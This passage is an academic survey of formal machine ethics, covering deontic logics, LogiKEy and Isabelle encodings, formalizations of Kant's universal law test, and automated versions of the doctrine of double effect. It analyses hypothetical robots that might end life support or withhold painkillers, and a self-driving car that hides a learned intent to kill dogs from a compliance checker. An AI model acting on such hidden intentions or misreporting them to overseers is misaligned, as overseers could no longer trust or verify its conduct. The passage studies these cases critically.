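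The word "not" here means only that the program cannot prove the statement. If the patient's chart omits what the medicine is for, the robot will stay silent, just as it would if the chart said the medicine was not for seizures. A cautious programmer can write the first rule with the stronger condition ¬seizure_medicine, which holds only if the chart explicitly says so. The robot then needs another rule, such as calling a doctor, for charts that omit the medicine's purpose.

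A program can have several answer sets, or none. The rules "stay silent unless you tell the nurse" and "tell the nurse unless you stay silent" have two, one for each option. The programmer can add constraints that remove forbidden combinations. But the language has no built-in operator for obligation, so the solver handles stay_silent like any other word and will combine it with tell_nurse unless the programmer rules that out.

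Input/output logic also works with rules, but it keeps norms separate from statements of fact. Each norm is a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b is required", and a procedure computes which requirements the facts trigger. The pairs are neither true nor false, which avoids a puzzle Jørgen Jørgensen raised in 1937 about how one command could follow logically from another if commands have no truth value.

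### Two robots in an intensive care unit

At a 2005 AAAI symposium, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. Bringsjord and colleagues described the hospital example more fully the following year.

The example is set on a night in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could end life support without authorization and so provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money.

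SDL fits this case poorly because it doesn't represent agents. "It ought to be that the second patient gets her painkiller" doesn't specify whether R1, R2 or a nurse has to provide it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by John Horty, for which Yuko Murakami had worked out the axioms. It has one operator for "agent α sees to it that p" and another for "α ought to see to it that p". In logics of this family, an agent sees to it that p if its choice guarantees p whatever the other agents do.

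Four ethical codes compete to govern the robots. Two are harsh and roughly utilitarian, and two are closer to common sense. Bringsjord and colleagues also graded the four possible outcomes by hand. The best is that both patients get their treatment, and the worst is that neither does. They then asked whether the best outcome follows from each code:

| Code | R1's duty | R2's duty | Does the best outcome follow? |
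|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | End life support | None stated | No |
| Harsh, extended | End life support | Delay the painkiller | No |
| Humane | None stated | Do not delay the painkiller | No |
| Humane, extended | Do not end life support | Do not delay the painkiller | Yes |

The shorter humane code fails because it has no rule for R1. It is compatible with the best outcome but does not guarantee it. The positive result also assumes that the robots carry out their strictest obligations, those they are obligated to be obligated to meet, and that the code's duties are of this kind.

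Bringsjord and colleagues implemented the logic in Athena, an interactive theorem prover in which people can direct part of the reasoning. If the robots cannot determine what the code permits, they are to stop and wait for human overseers to decide.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are easy and suggest that readers can reproduce them with an ordinary first-order prover. The example mainly shows that one can state the question precisely enough for a machine to check. It doesn't test either robot in a real ward, and it avoids the situation Chisholm described because it assumes that both robots behave well. Bringsjord and colleagues list broken obligations as an open problem, since the people working alongside the robots will sometimes break theirs.

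### Comparing logics with LogiKEy

Each of these logics handles some cases better than others, and writing a new theorem prover for each one would take a lot of work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, which avoids this work by translating the candidate logics into classical higher-order logic, a very expressive language for which good provers already exist. Higher-order logic can be used to make general statements about properties and functions, as well as about things, as in first-order logic.

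LogiKEy represents a sentence as a function that takes a world and returns true or false. The obligation operator of SDL then becomes an ordinary definition:

(Oφ)(w) = ∀v (R(w, v) → φ(v)),

where R(w, v) means that world v is acceptable from world w. One more line requires every world to have at least one acceptable world, and axiom D follows. For dyadic logic, the definition uses a ranking instead, with v ≽ y meaning that v is at least as good as y:

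O(ψ|φ) = ∀v ((φ(v) ∧ ∀y (φ(y) → v ≽ y)) → ψ(v)).

A complete encoding of Lennart Åqvist's system E, a dyadic logic, takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle's Sledgehammer command sends questions to several automatic provers, and its model finder, Nitpick, looks for counterexamples. Benzmüller and colleagues cite a proof that the encoding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

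Benzmüller and colleagues compared standard deontic logic (SDL) and system E on a problem from European data protection law. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and they must erase data they have processed unlawfully. The researchers added a separate agreement requiring a company to keep data that it processes lawfully, and then supposed that it had processed some data unlawfully. With SDL, the model finder Nitpick found no situation in which all of this was true, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The prover could also derive an obligation to kill a person named Mary, who had nothing to do with the case. With system E, the same scenario did not lead to this result.

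The comparison is useful because the rules and the facts stay almost the same while the logic changes. LogiKEy keeps the logic, the ethical or legal theory and the case in separate layers, so researchers who get an absurd result can check each layer for the fault. A designer can also add axioms from a moral theory, such as Kant's, to an existing logic.

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) tried LogiKEy on a longer legal text. SDL was adequate for the sample of prohibited practices in Article 5, and the logic of Carmo and Jones handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a provider's duty to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules. Duties that belong to particular agents were harder to formalize. The provers derived most of the axioms of a logic combining time, agency and obligation, but Nitpick could not find a model for it,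 probably because the logic has only infinite models. Lawniczak then added agents to the logic of Carmo and Jones in two ways. The first version could assign duties only to general types of agent, and the second was more flexible but had difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations. Other parts of the Act also require a logic to express belief, exceptions and vague terms, often in the same sentence, so solving each problem in a separate logic isn't enough.

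By 2026, researchers had also used LogiKEy to formalize the right to know, the right to mental privacy, and legal reasoning that weighs competing values. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) uses it to check the reasoning of language models and lets researchers switch between several logics, including SDL. In their logic course, Benzmüller and colleagues show how a language model can draft a formal version of an ordinary sentence, which the provers and Nitpick then test for unintended consequences.

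LogiKEy's developers consider this freedom to change the logic its main advantage. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) argue in *Many Logics, One Methodology* that a system built on one fixed logic can hide assumptions from its users. They also acknowledge that many proofs of faithfulness exist only on paper. Researchers have begun to check them by machine, so far for propositional and first-order modal logic.

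### Where the premises come from

A sound prover guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, whatever they are. In the hospital example, the extended harsh code and the same assumption about strict obligations imply that R1 ends life support and R2 withholds the painkiller. That proof is as valid as the one for the humane code. The preference for the humane code came from the people who graded the outcomes before the prover started. Likewise, dyadic logic derives obligations from a ranking of worlds that someone has to supply.

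Bringsjord and colleagues accept this limit and call their approach "impotent" where people cannot formulate an ethical code. Even a code that people can formulate may leave much undecided. They sketch Asimov's First Law as a formula under which a robot ought to see to it that p does not happen if p is injurious to a human. No axiom of deontic logic helps the robot decide whether the predicate Injurious applies to an unwelcome reminder or a broken confidence.

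Translating English into logic can also introduce wrong premises. To fit the AI Act into Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak included the sentence that a provider whose system complies with the rules must not take corrective action. A footnote credits a reader with suggesting that "need not" might be more appropriate. If c stands for "the provider takes corrective action", "must not" becomes O¬c and "need not" becomes ¬Oc. A prover accepts either as a premise, but O¬c would forbid a provider from fixing a system that already meets the legal minimum.

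## Kant's universal law test as a program

A deontic logic derives duties only from rules or rankings that someone has supplied. Kant's universal law test appeals to programmers because it seems to need neither. A maxim fails the test if willing it together with its universal adoption leads to a contradiction, and theorem provers are good at finding contradictions.

Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, considers three ways to build this check. The simplest is bare consistency, where the machine deduces what follows from a maxim and the facts and rejects the maxim if it finds a contradiction. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, had already warned that such a test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. For example, the machine would find no contradiction in "Everyone who needs money makes a false promise to get it" unless it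 was also given the fact that people stop believing promises nobody keeps.

The second design adds this kind of common-sense knowledge. Most of it has exceptions, so the machine would need nonmonotonic reasoning. People usually believe a friend's promise, for example, but not after the friend has broken three. In the third design, the machine checks whether a new maxim coheres with those it already has. Powers compares this to belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. A care robot that reports every missed dose, for example, could not add a maxim of keeping patients' secrets without dropping or narrowing one of the two.

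Powers did not turn any of these designs into a formal system. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, still described formalizing the universal law test as an open problem. The categorical imperative is Kant's basic moral principle, and the test applies its first formulation.

### What counts as a contradiction

A programmer also has to decide what kind of contradiction to look for. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard compared three answers in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985).

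On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. In a world where everyone makes false promises, the practice of promising would not exist, so nobody could make a false promise. The test works for acts that depend on a convention but not for acts like killing, which remain possible however many people do them. A standard example of the problem is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. On the teleological interpretation, a maxim fails if it conflicts with a natural purpose, so a program would need a list of natural purposes.

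On the practical interpretation, which Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if it defeats its own purpose once everyone adopts it. False promises would no longer get anyone money. The mother's maxim fails too, because she has to be alive to sleep, and if all mothers acted as she does, her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

The two recent formalizations of the test use the practical interpretation. It covers both promises and killings, and it gives the machine something fairly definite to check, namely whether the act would still achieve its goal. Scholars disagree about whether Kant intended this interpretation. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical interpretation is more faithful to Kant's text.

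### A version in Isabelle

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the test to an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, using about 100 lines of code. A maxim M consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. In the standard example, C is being short of cash, A is falsely promising to repay a loan, and G is getting some easy money. Three definitions follow:

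- An agent s wills M if C → A(s) is true in every world, so that s does the act whenever the circumstances hold.
- M is effective for s if G comes about exactly when s wills M.
- M is not universalizable if it is ineffective in every world where everyone wills it.

The new axiom prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. The model finder Nitpick found a situation in which the axiom fails in the original logic, so adding it makes the logic stronger. Nitpick also found a model of the enlarged logic, which shows that it is consistent.

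Singh then used eight tests to compare the new system with the original logic alone and with a system based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 partial formalization of Kant, which holds that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. The tests cover, among other things, whether obligations can contradict each other, whether the system represents maxims as well as acts, and whether it can prohibit both conventional acts like false promising and natural acts like killing. Singh's system passes all eight, and the original logic passes none. Kroy's passes two, because it is stronger than the original logic and its obligations apply to everyone alike.

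Singh checked the formalization against these tests while writing it, so its perfect score is not independent evidence that it works. The tests also don't check whether the system permits a harmless maxim.

This gap matters because of how Singh defines "well-formed". The definition is meant to exclude empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. It requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) to be true in every world. But a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. So C must be true and both G and A(s) must be false in every world, which means the agent never does the act and the goal never comes about.

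There is therefore no world in which everyone wills a well-formed maxim. The definition of "not universalizable" covers only such worlds, so every well-formed maxim meets it automatically. Read literally, the axiom prohibits every maxim it applies to.

The proofs about lying and joking have the same problem. Korsgaard argued that a lie needs someone to believe it, while a joke only needs to amuse. Singh therefore defines a lie as a falsehood told knowingly for a goal that requires belief, and adds the premise that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. But the steps of the lying proof cite only the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness and the assumption that the circumstances hold, not this definition or premise. The joking proof starts from the same three assumptions, so the same steps would also prove that joking is prohibited. To show that joking is permissible,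 it cites the definition of a joke, but neither the new axiom nor the premise about trust. If nothing can be both permissible and prohibited, the joking proof's assumptions conflict with the axiom.

A third proof concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argued that you may lie to him, because he is hiding his intentions and so is lying to you. Singh formalizes several premises for this argument, including that people do not believe statements they think are lies. According to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the common-sense premises, which are too weak to produce a prohibition.

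A small change to the definition would bring it closer to Singh's explanation. A maxim could count as well-formed if C can be true without G and without A(s), instead of always being true without them. The lying proof would then need the premise about trust. If everyone lied, nobody would believe the lie, so the goal would fail and the axiom would prohibit the maxim. The argument would not apply to jokes, because a joke's goal does not require belief.

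### The false promise, step by step

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, describes a logic designed for the practical interpretation, with operators for willing and causing. Olson writes the proofs by hand. The main example concerns Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan. A maxim in this logic has only an act and a purpose:

M = For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has travel money).

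The logic turns the maxim M into a universal law by replacing the names with variables. The law is then that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. M is permissible if no contradiction follows when Karli wills both M and this law. The logic is too expressive for any program to always establish that no contradiction follows, and Olson treats a maxim as impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible.

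The proof uses three rules about rational agents. Nobody wills both a statement and its opposite. Anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose. The proof also needs three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets someone the money only if the other person believes it.
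- **B3.** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The contradiction then takes six steps:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, someone else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills a world in which promising does not get anyone travel money.
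4. In particular, she wills that her own false promise does not cause her to have the money.
5. She also wills M, so she wills that her false promise does cause her to have the money.
6. She therefore wills a statement and its opposite, which the first rule excludes.

The system concludes that M is impermissible, although none of B1, B2 or B3 includes the claim that false promises are wrong. Olson considers this the main advantage over systems that start from a list of duties.

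But B3 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. Under another of Olson's rules, acting on a maxim includes doing the act. If Karli acts on M, she makes a false promise. By B3, nobody then believes promises, and by B2, her promise gets her no money. Yet acting on M also implies that her promise does get her money. So M contradicts itself even if Karli is the only person who ever acts on it.

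With B3, the test would also reject honest borrowing. If the background facts included a single false promise by a stranger, nobody would believe any promise to repay. Karli could not get the money with an honest promise either, so her honest maxim would also lead to a contradiction. In reality, people keep lending despite a fair number of broken promises. Olson acknowledges this and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If the premise were that trust disappears only when most borrowers lie, deriving the contradiction would again require the universal law, along with a stronger version of B1 to make most borrowers liars.

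Olson's murder example does need the universal law. Karli considers killing a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. The background facts are that this works only if nobody murders Karli, and that someone else wants the job. If everyone with this purpose killed their rivals, that person would kill Karli. Without the universal law, the background facts don't prevent her plan from working.

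### Helping others for the sake of leisure

Olson's third example is the maxim of never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Olson assumes that every rational agent needs someone's help to stay alive and must be alive to will anything. So Karli wills a world in which she is dead, even though she must be alive to will it.

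The logic defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Olson therefore derives that Karli is obligated to help someone for the purpose of having leisure. The paper paraphrases this as an obligation to help someone, but that leaves out the purpose in the formula, and helping people usually takes up leisure time.

This oddity can become a contradiction within the logic. Acting on a maxim implies that the act causes the purpose. So if it is a background fact that helping does not give Karli leisure, the maxim of helping for the sake of leisure is both obligatory and impermissible. The definition of obligation is at fault because it reverses the act but keeps the purpose. The proof shows only that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure.

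The proof also depends on everyone wanting leisure. If Karli refused to help out of spite, the universal law would apply only to spiteful people. Kinder people could still keep her alive, so this contradiction would disappear, even though most people would think refusing out of spite is worse than refusing for the sake of leisure.

### People as ends, and the stolen watch

Lindner and Bentzen avoid universalization by formalizing Kant's second formulation, which says never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. Their program takes a model of the situation that lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goal of each action, and whom each event affects for better or worse. It applies two definitions:

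- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none does so negatively.
- An action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it brings about, affects that person and helps to cause a goal.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. A stricter version counts people as means if any direct consequence of the action affects them, even if that consequence plays no part in achieving the goal.

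In the care case, suppose the robot tells the nurse about the missed dose so that the patient gets her medicine. The disclosure upsets the patient, but the goal benefits her, so the program permits it. If the robot's only goal is to keep the ward's records complete, it uses her merely as a means, and the program forbids it to tell the nurse. The modeler must decide for the program whether getting the medicine benefits a patient who has refused it. Olson similarly objects that this approach rests on an informal and subjective notion of how actions affect people.

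The program also forbids Bob from giving Alice flowers if his only goal is to cheer up Celia, who enjoys seeing Alice happy. Everyone benefits, but Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. If it were, the program would permit the same gift. A programmer can make this change by adding an entry to a list, although a person would have to care about Alice.

The definitions permit Bob to let Alice drown, because ignoring her does not use her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle that favors, among permissible actions, the one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

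Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, return to universalization but leave part of the test to observation. Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. Let C(a) stand for agent a's reasons and A(a) for the act. The theft passes only if

◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)),

where P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and the arrow means that an agent takes the reasons to justify the act. So the shopper must be able to believe that he could still get away with the theft if everyone with his reasons stole. He can't, because shops would install better security.

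Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Their approach takes the formula from philosophy and uses evidence to determine whether it is true. This would have caught the problem with Olson's B3, since anyone who studied lending would find that people still believe promises even though some borrowers lie. But nobody can observe a world in which everyone steals, so evidence about it is always indirect.

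### Tailored maxims and redescribed acts

All versions of the universal law test take a maxim as input, and someone can often word the maxim so that it passes. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie, and lenders would hardly notice. Singh treats this as a limitation of the system and proposes future work on identifying morally relevant circumstances.

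Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly for this reason, and the step that replaces names with variables would also remove "John Doe". But some circumstances matter. Olson wants to permit a surgeon to cut into a willing patient, so the description of the act has to include the patient's consent. A dishonest borrower could add irrelevant details to that description too.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) instead requires the agent to state its reasons as generally as it holds them. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren because she is late for a meeting with her boss and traffic is heavy. This situation is rare, so the siren would still work if every driver in it did the same, and this narrow maxim passes. But if she would also use the siren when late to collect her children, her real reason is that she needs to be on time and can get away with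 it. If all drivers acted on that reason, the city would start checking on them. The broader maxim therefore fails, and she can't rely on the narrow one because it is less general than her real reason.

This is a good reply to people who disguise their reasons, but it works less well for a machine whose program contains only the narrow rule. An ambulance programmed to use its siren only for meetings with the boss has no broader reason to uncover. The designer may have one, and Kim and colleagues treat the designer as the agent when software drives the ambulance. Applying the test then requires knowing why the designer wrote the rule, which the code may not show.

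The description of the act causes similar trouble. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of her murdering Jan, and that a maxim describing the act this way might pass. The care robot's silence about a missed dose can also pass or fail depending on how the maxim describes it. One maxim is to keep a patient's secret so that she continues to trust the robot. If all robots did this, patients would still trust them. Another is to leave a missed dose unreported so that the nurse assumes all is well. If all robots did this, nurses would stop assuming so and check for themselves, and the maxim would defeat its own purpose.

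A bad description can also make the test forbid something harmless. Singh discusses a maxim whose circumstance is being a man, whose act is marrying another man, and whose goal is to share one's life with him. Critics of Kant worry that this maxim fails the test because human reproduction would stop if all men acted on it. Kantians often reply that the circumstance should be loving a man rather than being a man, and this version passes. But choosing this version requires knowing why people marry, and the test can't provide that knowledge.

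One response is to test general types of act instead of an individual agent's reasons. *An Interpretation and Defense of the Supreme Principle of Morality* argues that Kant's maxims have little to do with people's actual motives, and that the test applies to principles connecting a type of act with an end. This removes the incentive to invent a convenient motive, but someone still has to decide what type of act the robot's silence is. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, defends a reading of Kant that does not depend on a procedure, but a programmer needs one.

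Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment. The universal law test may therefore reduce the number of moral rules people have to write, but they would still need moral judgment to prepare its input.

### Whether Kant's ethics permits a Kantian machine

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected that building a Kantian machine may violate Kantian ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the categorical imperative is the law of an autonomous will, and this capacity for self-government entitles each person to equal respect. A true Kantian agent would have to be rational and free, but people who build a free machine to serve their own purposes treat it merely as a means.

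Hooker and Kim avoid the dilemma by accepting that today's machines are not free in the required sense. They regard the human programmer as the moral agent, and the programmer may give the machine only rules that a person could ethically give it. Such a machine has no autonomy to violate. It also isn't a genuine moral agent, but many designers only want a machine that behaves as if it were one.

Hooker and Kim (2019) argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, not an external one. On this view, if machines are one day free, giving them Kant's test would not make them less free, any more than having moral principles makes a person less free. This answers the worry that designers would take away a machine's freedom by making it ethical, but not the complaint that they built it to be used. By Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, a hospital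 that commissioned a free machine to deliver medicine would have to count the machine's own good among its goals.

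## The doctrine of double effect as a formula

Kant's second formulation forbids using people merely as a means. The doctrine of double effect applies a similar distinction to harms: a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong as an aim or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than necessary. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version has four conditions:

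- **Act:** the act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
- **Intention:** the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- **Means:** the bad effect does not produce the good one.
- **Benefit:** there is a proportionately serious reason to allow the bad effect.

Programmers usually test the doctrine on two cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the bystander can push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him. Both actions kill one person and save five, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths treats the cases alike. Most people, however, approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man.

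The doctrine fits this pattern. Saving five lives is a serious reason in both cases. Throwing a switch is morally indifferent, and Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia argue in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015) that pushing is too, unlike lying or stealing. The cases differ in whether saving the five depends on the trolley hitting the other person. Diverting the trolley would still save the five if the person on the side track jumped clear, but the five would die if the man pushed from the bridge did so. Not all philosophers accept these verdicts. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1985 paper made the pair of cases standard, argued in 2008 that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

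### A logic with beliefs and intentions

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic builds on the event calculus, which describes change in first-order logic. A fluent is a condition that can be true at one moment and false at another, such as "P₃ is dead". Holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at moment t, and happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at t. Axioms specify which fluents each event makes true or false.

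The logic adds mental-state operators that take an agent and a time. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B, D and I stand for belief, desire and intention. The obligation operator O also takes a situation σ, which works like the condition in dyadic deontic logic.

These operators prevent a false inference. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The prover for this logic, ShadowProver, avoids this mistake by temporarily replacing each statement about a mental state with a single symbol, so that it can't substitute terms inside the statement.

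An action α by agent a at time t complies with the doctrine, looking ahead to a horizon H, if it meets these conditions:

| Condition | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Act | The axioms do not prove O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| Benefit | Σ (utility of fluents α starts − utility of fluents α ends) > γ, summed over each moment from t + 1 to H |
| Intention (good effects) | The axioms prove I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for at least one good effect g |
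| Intention (bad effects) | The axioms do not prove I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for any bad effect b |
| Means | The axioms prove ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)) for every bad effect b and good effect g |

Ending a bad state counts as a good effect, and ending a good state counts as a bad effect. The symbol ▷ means "is a means to". The paper's printed formulas for the act and means conditions contain an extra negation and an extra subtraction, which would reverse their meaning, but the intended versions are clear from its prose.

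The threshold γ sets how much net good an action must do. In the tests, γ is 0.5, each death has a utility of −1 and everything else has a utility of 0. The trolley threatens two people, P₁ and P₂, instead of the usual five. Taken literally, the benefit formula doesn't count saving them as a benefit, because they are still alive and the action ends no deaths. The program has to compare the action with doing nothing, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate both. Once the danger has passed, the comparison gives two deaths avoided minus one caused, or +1 at each moment.

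The result also depends on the horizon, because the sum counts each death again at every later moment. In the push case, the trolley hits the pushed man, P₃, at moment 3. Without the push, it would hit P₁ at moment 4 and P₂ at moment 5. If each death counts from the moment of collision, the running total is −1 at moments 3 and 4, 0 at moment 5 and +1 at moment 6. A program with a horizon of only five moments would therefore reject the push for doing too little good.

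To decide whether a bad effect is a means to the good one, the program deletes every axiom that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then does not occur, the bad effect was a means. Without P₃, the diverted trolley still misses P₁ and P₂, so P₃'s death is a side effect of the switch. In the push case, nothing stops the trolley without the man who is pushed, so his death counts as a means, and this is the only condition the push fails.

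The two cases have 39 and 38 axioms. Simulating both cases, with and without the action, took about 3.1 seconds in total, and checking the remaining conditions took another 1.1 seconds. These are small problems, with three people and a single action to assess.

Deleting every axiom that mentions a person can give the wrong answer when the harm and the benefit both fall on that person. Suppose the care robot tells the nurse about the missed dose, which upsets the patient, and the nurse then persuades her to take it. If the program deletes the axioms that mention the patient, nobody takes the dose, so it treats her distress as a means to her treatment and forbids the robot to tell the nurse. But the plan would work just as well if telling the nurse didn't upset the patient. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same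 objects.

They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to cause the harm. They leave it out of the program because it requires reasoning about what the agent would do if things were different, which is hard to compute. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), says that a full formalization of the doctrine needs this kind of reasoning.

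### Building a compliant agent or checking an existing one

Designers can use the formula to build an agent that reasons in this logic from the start, or add it to an existing system as a checker, much as engineers use software to verify other software.

Checking whether a system complies with the doctrine of double effect requires information about what it intends as well as what it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies, although their actions are the same.

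The checker also can't infer intentions from a utility function. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. The system must therefore expose its intentions and prohibitions to the checker. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to check a system that reveals only its inputs and actions. Such a system could describe its intentions in words, but the checker would then depend on those descriptions being true.

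Intentions are easiest to identify in classical planners, because a user gives them an explicit goal. Each action has preconditions and a list of facts it adds or deletes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest counting one effect as a means to another if it is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect. But a programmer could describe the push as a single action that adds both the man's death and the rescue. With no later action in the plan, the death would not count as a means to the rescue, and the push would pass this test.

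Systems that plan under uncertainty to maximize a reward are harder to check, because they have no goal apart from the reward. Their designers would have to separate the good and bad features of each state and add explicit goal states.

### Tracing causes and imagining alternatives

Berreby and colleagues use a simpler event calculus in answer set programming, with no operator for intention. One part of their program contains no ethics and describes where the people are, how the trolley moves and what each event causes. A separate part contains the doctrine. The agent can choose either the switch or the push in the same situation.

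The solver traces chains of causes. An event causes the fluents it starts, and a fluent helps cause an event if it is one of that event's preconditions. In the push case, the chain runs as follows:

1. The push puts the man on the track.
2. His presence there and the trolley's arrival lead to a crash.
3. The crash kills him and stops the trolley.
4. Stopping the trolley prevents the crash that would have killed the five.

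The program counts an event as undesirable if it ends someone's right, here the right to life. It forbids any action that causes an undesirable event that prevents another, so it forbids the push. It permits the switch because the switch itself prevents the crash with the five people, and the crash on the side track prevents nothing. If the programmer swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, the benefit condition forbids the switch too.

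Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, instead ask whether the agent would have reached its goal without the harm. They adapt the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. The program finds background facts that explain what happened and keeps them fixed. It then makes the harm false, overriding any rule that would produce it, and classifies the harm as a means if the goal no longer follows.

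This test works better for the care robot case than a test that deletes the patient. The program can make "the patient is upset" false while leaving her on the ward, and she still takes her medicine, so her distress is a side effect.

The counterfactual test can fail when there is a backup cause. Berreby and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. The same problem can arise in war. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2015), in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, report using the test to distinguish terror bombing, which kills civilians to make the enemy surrender, from attacks on military targets that kill civilians as a side effect. But if a second squadron would kill as many civilians if the first did not, the enemy would surrender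 even without the first squadron's killings, and the test would misclassify those killings as a side effect.

A variant called the loop case led the philosopher Frances Kamm to propose a doctrine of triple effect. The side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man on that track. Double effect forbids diverting the trolley, since hitting the man is the means of saving the five, but most philosophers think diverting it is permissible. Kamm distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. The bystander diverts the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. If the loop is empty and the bystander must also push the man onto it, both doctrines forbid the plan.

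In *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira add fog to the loop case, so that the agent at first believes the side track is straight. Given that belief, the program classifies the man's death as a side effect. When the fog lifts and the agent learns that the track loops, the same test classifies his death as a means. The verdict depends on what the agent believes when it acts, which suits a doctrine about intention.

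### What a machine intends

Intention has surprisingly little effect in these programs. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system, an agent intends whatever it has an obligation to do, provided it knows the situation and believes it has the obligation. The programmers gave the agent an obligation to keep P₁ and P₂ alive, so it intends to do that. Because they gave it no obligation to kill P₃, the prover cannot derive that it intends his death, even when it pushes him, so only the means condition rules out the push.

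Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. If their program implemented this by dropping the means condition, it would approve the push.

Berreby and colleagues merge the intention and means conditions, arguing that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. This gives a machine without mental states a definite set of intentions, which anyone can read from its causal model. The merged condition does not cover the car that likes killing dogs, because the car's malice makes no difference to the chain of causes.

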